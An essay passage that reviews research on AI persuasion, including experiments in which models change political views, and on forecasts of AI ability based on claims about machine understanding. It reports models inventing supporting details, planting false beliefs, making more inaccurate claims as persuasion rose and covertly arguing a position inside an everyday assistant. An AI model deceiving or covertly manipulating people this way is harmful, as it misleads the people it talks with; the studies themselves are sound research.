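GPT-5's results show that at least one language model can plan how to change what someone believes, but not that it would have won the hidden persuasion game. Slater and colleagues told the models exactly which beliefs to produce, and the characters had no desires to discover and always went where the model sent them. In these respects the tasks resemble the revealed condition, in which o3 had already done well. Someone would have to run the hidden game with newer models to learn whether they question their listener before arguing.

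Even if a model has planning theory of mind, that doesn't show that persuasion requires it. In games against people with assigned values, o3 won about half the time while asking almost nothing and rarely choosing the facts that would have moved a rational listener. This is fairly good evidence that o3 persuaded people without planning around their beliefs. If o3 also lacked the ability to plan this way, it would be a counterexample to the claim that every successful persuader must have that ability, but its predecessor showed the ability when the rules of the game prompted it.

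Both conclusions are consistent with o3 responding to what its listeners said. In a game about ocean energy, one listener wrote that the health of the oceans mattered most to them. o3 replied that its proposal would build reefs and increase the number of species. It had invented these details but chosen them to fit what the listener had just said. Associating caring about the sea with liking reefs would be enough to produce this reply, so o3 may have needed only to track the listener's stated wishes, without a causal model of the listener's mind.

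Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than o3 at persuading listeners who are motivated to examine an argument closely, because people can use planning theory of mind to tailor their arguments to those listeners. They have not yet tested this.

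## Political persuasion by supplying facts

A chatbot might change people's political views while knowing little about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) investigated what makes chatbots persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models.

### Measuring a change of attitude

Adults in the UK each rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group gave ratings without a persuasive conversation.

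effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 45, the control group ends at 46 and the other group ends at 55. The effect is nine percentage points. Everyone may have moved by nine points, or one person in ten may have moved by 90, so the effect doesn't mean that 9 percent of people changed sides.

### What made the models more persuasive

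The best-known figures from the study are that post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive and prompting up to 27 percent. Both are relative gains. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60:

(10.60 − 8.34) / 8.34 = 0.27

The 27 percent is therefore a gain of about 2.3 points. The 51 percent probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

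| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion training, Llama 3.1 8B | about 6 | about 3 | 51% |
| Persuasion training, two Llama models together | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
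| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's belief would move. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the listener saw the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers also trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no detectable difference.

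The figure for model size is a projection from a fitted line. Among commercial models alone, the gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points and may have been zero. Developers' own post-training seems to matter more, because two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

To test personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's first rating and written reasons for it. In other versions they also supplied details such as age, education and party, either in training or to the reward model. Personalisation increased persuasion by no more than one point in any version.

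### Counting claims

The researchers attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims that a model makes in a conversation. "Rents in Leeds rose last year" is such a claim, and "everyone deserves a decent home" is not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Models received one of eight prompts, with instructions such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or supply information. The information prompt produced the most claims and the largest change in attitude. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

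Across every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75 percent among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, so they don't explain why one listener changed their mind and another didn't.

Newer models may make even more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model given the same persuasion prompt, compared with 0.70 in the *Science* study.

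### Why accuracy fell

A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then checked all 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. Accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. With the information prompt, 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

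The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

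False claims probably do not persuade better than true ones and are more likely a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pressed for 25 facts instead of five probably runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts to guess.

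### Whether more claims cause more persuasion

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so differences in the prompts caused the differences in persuasion. They did not assign the number of claims at random, and a prompt that asks for facts also changes a response's length, tone and choice of arguments.

The reward model's results give reason to doubt that supplying more facts fully explains the persuasion. The reward model raised the Llama models' effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain, so the reward model must have been selecting mainly for something else. It scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, so it may have favoured replies that suited what the listener had just said.

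Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a causal test. They set AI models against champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The models were clearly more persuasive. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), had found too little evidence to say whether models or people were more persuasive overall. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited some models to the length and speed of a debater's messages.

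| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | about 5 | 9.7 |
| AI with limits | 55 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 37 | about 13.9 |

The debaters' claim counts are worked out from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, after coaching.

The limits removed all of AI's lead over the coached debaters, which is good evidence that the lead depends on how much AI can write in the time available. The result is weaker evidence that the number of claims in particular explains the lead, because the limits also changed length and speed. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers included both in their analysis.

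The table also shows that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters persuaded more per claim. Extra claims also seem to matter less when there are already many. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2.

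In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested how well an AI could persuade people without using facts. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the AI argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned argument. The AI used stories and appeals to empathy instead, so the two versions differed in more than the missing facts. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that the content of the arguments accounts for much of their effect.

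The amount of content mattered less. In another version, the AI kept its replies short and made 18 claims instead of 26. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, and the data make it unlikely that the shorter replies reduced the effect by more than 1.5 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected reduction was about 2.6 points. Eight more facts may add little once a believer has heard a good answer to each of their reasons.

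Facts also seem to change people's attitudes more than their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the first experiment, telling the models to supply information about the issue nearly tripled their effect on support for the petition but made no difference to signing, which rose by about 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with other prompts. In the second experiment, the same prompt was the least effective of eight at getting signatures. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among people who did, perhaps because supporters had less need of reasons and only needed to be asked.

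### The 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven commercial models on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. It measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so one percentage point in its results represents one person in every hundred.

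Their first study had 12,988 participants and compared chatbots with human persuaders, who appeared in campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the video for that issue blank, so the researchers used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots beat a standard form of campaigning, but they had far longer to persuade people, writing 614 words in a typical conversation. The comparison with debaters better shows how models do against people in the same kind of exchange.

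Chen and colleagues also reused the information prompt from the *Science* study, in this study and in a second one with 6,157 participants, but the prompt did not help every model.

| Model | Effect with a plain prompt (points) | Effect with the information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first study | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
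| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second study | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop for GPT-4.1 is too large for that. GPT-5's effect fell by nearly half. Averaged over all the models, the information prompt made no difference.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with attitude change. Urging the listener to act, for example by calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this far more with the plain prompt. But a chatbot may urge action because the listener has already been persuaded. The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the link between claims and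 persuasion, but it does show that asking for facts is an unreliable way to make a model more persuasive, and that a model can persuade very well without being asked for them.

### How long the effects last, and how often they occur

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

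All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant to use in daily life. For some of them, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Among other participants, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

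The stealth group's views shifted little, partly because basic income seldom came up. The subject never arose for 40 percent of the group, and even among the rest, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The assistant wrote about 54 words on basic income in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Such a small effect is what we would expect if persuasion depends on supplying a lot of relevant material.

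### Knowing the listener and knowing the subject

The small gain from personalisation suggests that a detailed model of the individual adds little to political persuasion. Two other results support this. In the *Science* study, one of the eight prompts told the model to draw out the listener's views before arguing, and it did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. In the stealth experiment, the assistant had four weeks to get to know its users before it started, but its remarks were still ineffective. The simplest explanation is that most people respond to a given argument in much the same way.

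The personalisation experiments compared models that had a file on the listener with models that didn't, but both could read what the listener wrote during the conversation. The results therefore show that the file added little, but they don't show how much the models gained from the conversation itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were about three points more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message from them. A conversation lets a model answer objections, but it also gives the model room to make more claims.

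Some evidence suggests that messages persuade more when they answer the particular listener. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message written to answer a believer's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers didn't test an untailored message, so they can't say how much of this effect came from the tailoring. In the benchmark, attitudes changed more when replies took up the listener's earlier points, though this is only a correlation. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which an attitude to immigration shifted clearly only when researchers matched messages to people. Tailoring may matter more on some subjects than on others, and answering what someone has just said may matter more than knowing their age and party. As with o3's reply about reefs, none of this requires planning theory of mind.

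Knowledge of the subject is harder to do without. Suppose a chatbot argues for free bus travel by saying that car traffic fell by 12 percent in a town that tried it. To produce this claim, the chatbot needs some representation of the fact that less traffic is a reason for free buses. A claim about the colour of the buses would be as easy to check but would not persuade anyone. Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if knowledge helps.

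The 12 percent doesn't have to be true, though. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The persuader therefore needs to know which claims would support its case, but not whether they are true. A model could learn this from many arguments about free buses, where one side cites falling traffic and the other cites the cost to taxpayers. It would not need a causal model of why people leave their cars at home, and it might be unable to predict the effects of free buses in a town it had never read about.

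## Forecasts that rest on what machines do or do not understand

When people predict that AI will be unable to do some job, they often give its lack of understanding as the reason. The argument usually has this form:

1. The job requires understanding.
2. Current AI systems lack that understanding.
3. They will not gain it soon.
4. So the job is safe from AI for now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 argument started from what the builders didn't understand, whereas this one concerns the machine. Its conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

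Chess is a case where the first premise failed. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter* recounts that it couldn't even play checkers. Playing chess at that level turned out not to require general intelligence, which Deep Blue lacked.

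The second premise can be false without anyone noticing, because a system may have an ability that it doesn't normally use. When o1-preview couldn't see the listener's values in the persuasion game, it rarely won until a change in the rules prompted it to ask about them. Someone who had watched only the ordinary games would have concluded that it couldn't question a listener and use the answers.

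The third premise can go out of date quickly. Two Claude models from 2024 almost never managed to plant a false belief in someone's mind, but GPT-5 usually managed it in 2025.

"Understanding" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If understanding the woman whose father has died means representing that she is grieving, it is plausible that writing her a letter requires it, but doubtful that machines lack it, since researchers have found emotion concepts inside a language model. If it means having lost someone, machines do lack it, but there is little reason to think the letter requires it, because readers already rate machine-written letters of this kind as compassionate. The argument looks strongest when it uses the first meaning for what the letter requires and the second for what machines lack, but then its conclusion does not follow.

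### Putting numbers on the premises

Suppose AI will certainly manage a task if the task doesn't need understanding. Let n be the chance that it does need understanding, and let g be the chance that AI has or gains that understanding in time, if it is needed. Then

chance of success = (1 − n) + n × g

A forecaster who accepts the whole argument might put n at 0.9 and g at 0.1. The chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. If the forecaster becomes unsure whether the task needs understanding and lowers n to 0.5, the chance rises to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

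| Forecaster's view | n | g | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every premise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Unsure whether the task needs understanding | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Unsure whether AI will lack it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Unsure about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the forecaster still thinks AI has only a 10% chance of gaining understanding, but now expects it to do the job. Examples of foolish mistakes by current systems are mainly evidence about g. Even if the forecaster concluded from them that g was zero, the chance of success in that row would still be 0.5.

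Assuming certain success is optimistic, because a task that needs no understanding may still be too expensive or illegal to automate. If AI has only a 60 percent chance of managing such a task, the forecasts in the first two rows become 0.15 and 0.35, and the second is still more than twice the first.

Choosing n and g separately would also be a mistake, because a network trained on translations gets a lower loss if it keeps track of whatever good translation depends on. A convincing argument that translators must keep track of who owns which towel is therefore also a reason to expect training to produce a network that does. For tasks with many recorded examples, an argument that raises n should usually raise g as well. This applies much less to rare situations, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

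### Hofstadter on machine translation

Hofstadter made the argument at length in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*. Google had recently rebuilt its translation program around neural networks, and he tried it on passages from books he was reading and a few sentences of his own. One described a couple who own two of everything, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that spelled out which car was hers and which was his. The program translated this into English as "his own car and his own car".

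A German passage said that female scholars had no place at all at Vienna's university. The program translated this as "scientists did not question anyway". When it translated a Chinese memoir, it described a man who supervised graduate students as a graduate student.

Hofstadter concluded that the program had no ideas behind its words. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix this, but Hofstadter doubted it, because more data would only relate more words to other words. He thought machines would translate well only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", which he believed was "extremely far away" but did not call impossible. Longreads' *Translation Is Messy* (2018) made the forecast stronger, recommending the essay under a headline that Google Translate would never be very good at translation.

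Hofstadter described Google Translate accurately. The mathematician and computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, who thought parts of the essay were badly wrong, agreed in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) that the program did not usually match even good human translators. By Hofstadter's own account, his forecast was much less accurate. In an interview five years later, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), he listed translation, along with chess, Go, answering difficult questions and writing poetry, among the supposedly unreachable goals that AI had begun to reach. He called it traumatic to see his core beliefs collapse. Asked how soon AI would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

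He went wrong partly because he inferred what the network contained from what its designers had attempted. In 2018 he wrote that nobody was trying to create internal structures that could count as ideas. That was a fair description of the engineering, but training can produce structures that no engineer planned, such as the emotion vectors in Claude, and larger networks trained on more text have become far more capable. He also said in 2023 that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Several readers of the interview pointed out that a language model reads each word it has just written before choosing the next, which gives it a kind of loop.

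When a forecast like this fails, people can disagree about which premise was false. Hofstadter kept the first premise, that good translation requires understanding. In *Doug Hofstadter*, he told the interviewer, Amy Jo Kim, that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and that chatbots' words now do this a great deal. He inferred from this that chatbots have ideas, that they therefore think, and that they are therefore conscious to some degree. A sceptic could instead keep the second premise, that machines don't understand, and conclude that good translation never required understanding. Better translations support both views equally, so they can't settle which is right. To decide between them, someone would have to look inside the system or test it on cases where the two views imply different outputs. A translator can estimate how soon work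 will become scarce without settling this question.

His change of mind was also only partial. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. That claim concerns how far to trust such systems, which could still be excellent translators.

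Hofstadter said in 2018 that he would concede if a translation engine wrote an artistic novel in English verse, in rhyming iambic tetrameter, with wit and pathos. He deserves credit for naming a test, which most forecasters never do, but this one was too hard. He had once spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, and hardly any professional translator could do the same. Software could take over most commercial translation without coming close to passing. He later changed his mind because of other evidence. He had also admitted that he "fervently hopes" the day is far off, and that he tested the program partly to reassure himself, which are reasons to give his original forecast less weight.

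### Hanson on babbling

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, asked in *Better Babblers* (2017) how much of what people say requires understanding. He described knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. A writer with first-order knowledge knows which words are common. One with second-order knowledge also knows which word tends to follow a given word, one with third-order knowledge also knows which word tends to follow a given pair, and so on. The same idea applies to sentences, chapters, computer programs and mathematical theorems.

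Low-order correlations are easy to learn from a large body of text. Hanson thought they were enough for some kinds of translation, for games with clear rules and for physical tasks that a computer can simulate exactly. He argued that expertise in many other areas depends on "deep" structures that do not reduce to low-order correlations. After eighteen years of marking essays, he thought the median student mostly learned which words go together. When he set an exam question whose correct answer differed from the one those associations suggested, most students got it wrong. He called talk that relies on low-order correlations "babbling", and said this included most polite conversation and many inspirational lectures.

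He expected machines to get slowly better at babbling. As they improved, they would imitate poor student essays, and schools would have to work harder to stop students from using them. People would also avoid styles that machines had mastered, by making deeper sense, developing a distinctive manner, or using more irony and insider references.

Hanson's forecast about essays was right, and he made it five years before ChatGPT was released. Its main fault is that it was too modest, since students can now get good essays as well as poor ones. His forecast about style is hard to score because he gave no date and no way to measure how people talk.

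"Slowly" is the part of Hanson's forecast that has held up worst. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have expected machines to write essays long before they could do anything that depended on deep structure, although Hanson didn't claim they would be stuck at babbling. Within a decade, they were also writing computer programs and proving theorems. His distinction may still be sound, since a network that writes correct proofs may have learned the deep structure instead of managing without it. His exam method is also still useful, because a question where familiar associations lead to the wrong answer can show whether a system relies on them. Researchers posed such questions when they altered the laws of physics, and the bereaved woman poses one when she mentions her relief.

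### Altman on persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a prediction that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Lee (2023), writing for Fox News, reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

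Anyone who thought that persuasion requires a deep understanding of people would have predicted the opposite order, or expected both at once. Altman didn't say why he disagreed, but the persuasion experiments suggest a reason. A model can change people's minds by quickly supplying a lot of relevant material, even with little information about the listener.

The forecast is difficult to score because he defined neither threshold. If superhuman persuasion means changing opinions more than the best human persuaders can in a typed conversation, AI reached it in 2026, when it beat champion debaters. If it means doing better with the same number of words, AI did not reach it, because its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited how much and how fast it could write. If it means being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, no AI has come close. Most of the effect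 on the debaters' audiences faded within months.

On the first definition, Altman seems to have been right about the order, since current systems still do some intellectual work worse than experts. Whether persuasion came "well before" general superiority will depend on when general superiority arrives. AI also surpassed people at some kinds of mathematics in the same year, so persuasion was not unusually early.

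Altman later worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Accidental persuasion doesn't require a system to plan anything about its listeners, so this worry doesn't depend on whether it understands them.

### Inferring too much from one good answer

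People also make the opposite mistake of inferring from one convincing output that a system understands, and then expecting it to do everything a person with that understanding could do. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, Hofstadter called the inference of understanding the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which gave many people the feeling that it knew their innermost thoughts.

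Inferring one ability from another is often reasonable with people, because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who writes a thoughtful letter to a grieving friend can probably also tell when the friend wants to be left alone. Hofstadter's forecast about chess relied on the same kind of inference. If playing well requires general intelligence, a machine without it can't play well, and a machine that plays well must have it. Deep Blue showed that both conclusions were wrong by playing well without general intelligence.

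One good answer does count for something, but how much depends on the question. Suppose a forecaster thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be one of two systems. The first tracks how the writer feels and replies well to 95 percent of ordinary messages about a death. The second fills in a template and replies well to 80 percent. After one good reply, the chance that the chatbot is the first system is

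0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

That is barely better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that the message is the one about the beatings and the relief, which the first system would handle well 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. A single good reply then raises the chance that it came from the first system to 0.9. People usually share conversations with a chatbot because they are impressive, and seldom say how many others they tried, so these examples are weaker evidence.

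A large test can mislead in the same way if all of it comes from familiar conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but did far worse in hospitals, missing two thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, but it doesn't help a doctor who has not yet suspected the condition. The tool had found a surface regularity, and testing it on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

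### Computer-checked proofs and rejected papers

Both mistakes are easy to make about AI in 2026 because its recent record in research is uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan write of a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

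In the same month, AI systems were settling famous mathematical problems. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

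In 2023 Hofstadter mentioned a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He presented it as the kind of nonsense that was becoming rarer. Someone might have taken it as a sign that language models could not do serious mathematics because they did not understand it. The new proofs would have shown that person wrong within about three years, whether or not the systems understand mathematics. Lean accepts a proof if every step follows from the rules, regardless of what wrote it or how. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to settle what the prover understood.

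A checker also makes an unreliable system much more useful. If each independent attempt at a proof has a chance p of being correct, and a program can recognise a correct one, then

chance of at least one correct proof in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is over 99 percent. Without a way to tell which attempts are correct, picking one at random would still give only a 1 percent chance of a correct proof. A checker also helps during training, because engineers can reward a model automatically whenever its proof passes.

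Research papers have no such checker. A reviewer has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment answers it and whether the authors overlooked a simpler explanation. With the famous open problems, the question had already been chosen and stated precisely. So AI systems can produce accepted proofs and still have their papers rejected, and neither result shows how much they understand. It would be inconsistent to take the rejections as showing that AI doesn't understand research while dismissing the proofs as mere search.

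The gap is a good reason to forecast slower progress on open-ended work, but not to call that work safe. Kapoor and colleagues say only that agents cannot do open-ended AI research yet. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Questions to ask about a task

A forecaster can often make progress without deciding whether a task needs understanding, by asking who or what judges the output and how much the situation varies. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it sounds, while strangers who rate a consoling reply may be satisfied by a template. Variation matters because even the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly failed when researchers asked it for the force.

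A forecast should also account for how many steps depend on hidden states, such as what another person wants or fears. A system can guess one state correctly by luck or from a common pattern, but a long series of guesses leaves more room for error. Finally, the forecast should account for whether anyone will notice failures. Engineers can use the failures they notice to improve a system, as the Wright brothers did when they corrected their figures for lift. Unnoticed failures slow that improvement, but they also make a weak system look good, so people may adopt it too soon.

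Compare a condolence letter with five months of negotiation to buy a family firm from its founder:

| | Condolence letter | Buying the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The recipient, who is usually inclined to be kind | The founder at every step, and the buyer at the end |
| How much does the situation vary? | Most letters resemble many others, but a few must not | Each firm and founder is different, and new facts keep arriving |
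| How many steps depend on hidden states? | One | Dozens, involving the founder's lowest price, other bidders and feelings about selling |
| Is failure visible? | Seldom, because hurt readers rarely write back | A collapsed deal is visible, but paying too much may not be |

Language models can already write a letter that readers find compassionate, so that test needs no forecast. For the test of whether the letter would suit every bereaved person, the daughter who feels relief matters more than the average rating. A developer would have to look for cases like hers deliberately, since few recipients would report the failure.

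The negotiation is harder mainly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose it takes 60 messages, and each has a 98 percent chance of avoiding a serious blunder. The chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.98^60, or about 30 percent. That estimate is too pessimistic if a good negotiator can repair a blunder, and too optimistic if one misreading of the founder leads to others. An average score on single messages would be a poor guide to the whole negotiation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper Kapoor and Narayanan helped write proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The buyer can also change the task by having a person approve each message, which would catch some blunders before the founder saw them.

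The negotiation probably does require some model of the founder, but that alone doesn't mean an AI would fail at it. With n at 0.8 and g at 0.5, the formula gives a 60 percent chance of success. Better reasons for a lower estimate are unrelated to understanding. Private negotiations leave few complete records for a model to learn from. Each one also takes months, and nobody can replay it to see whether a different message would have worked.
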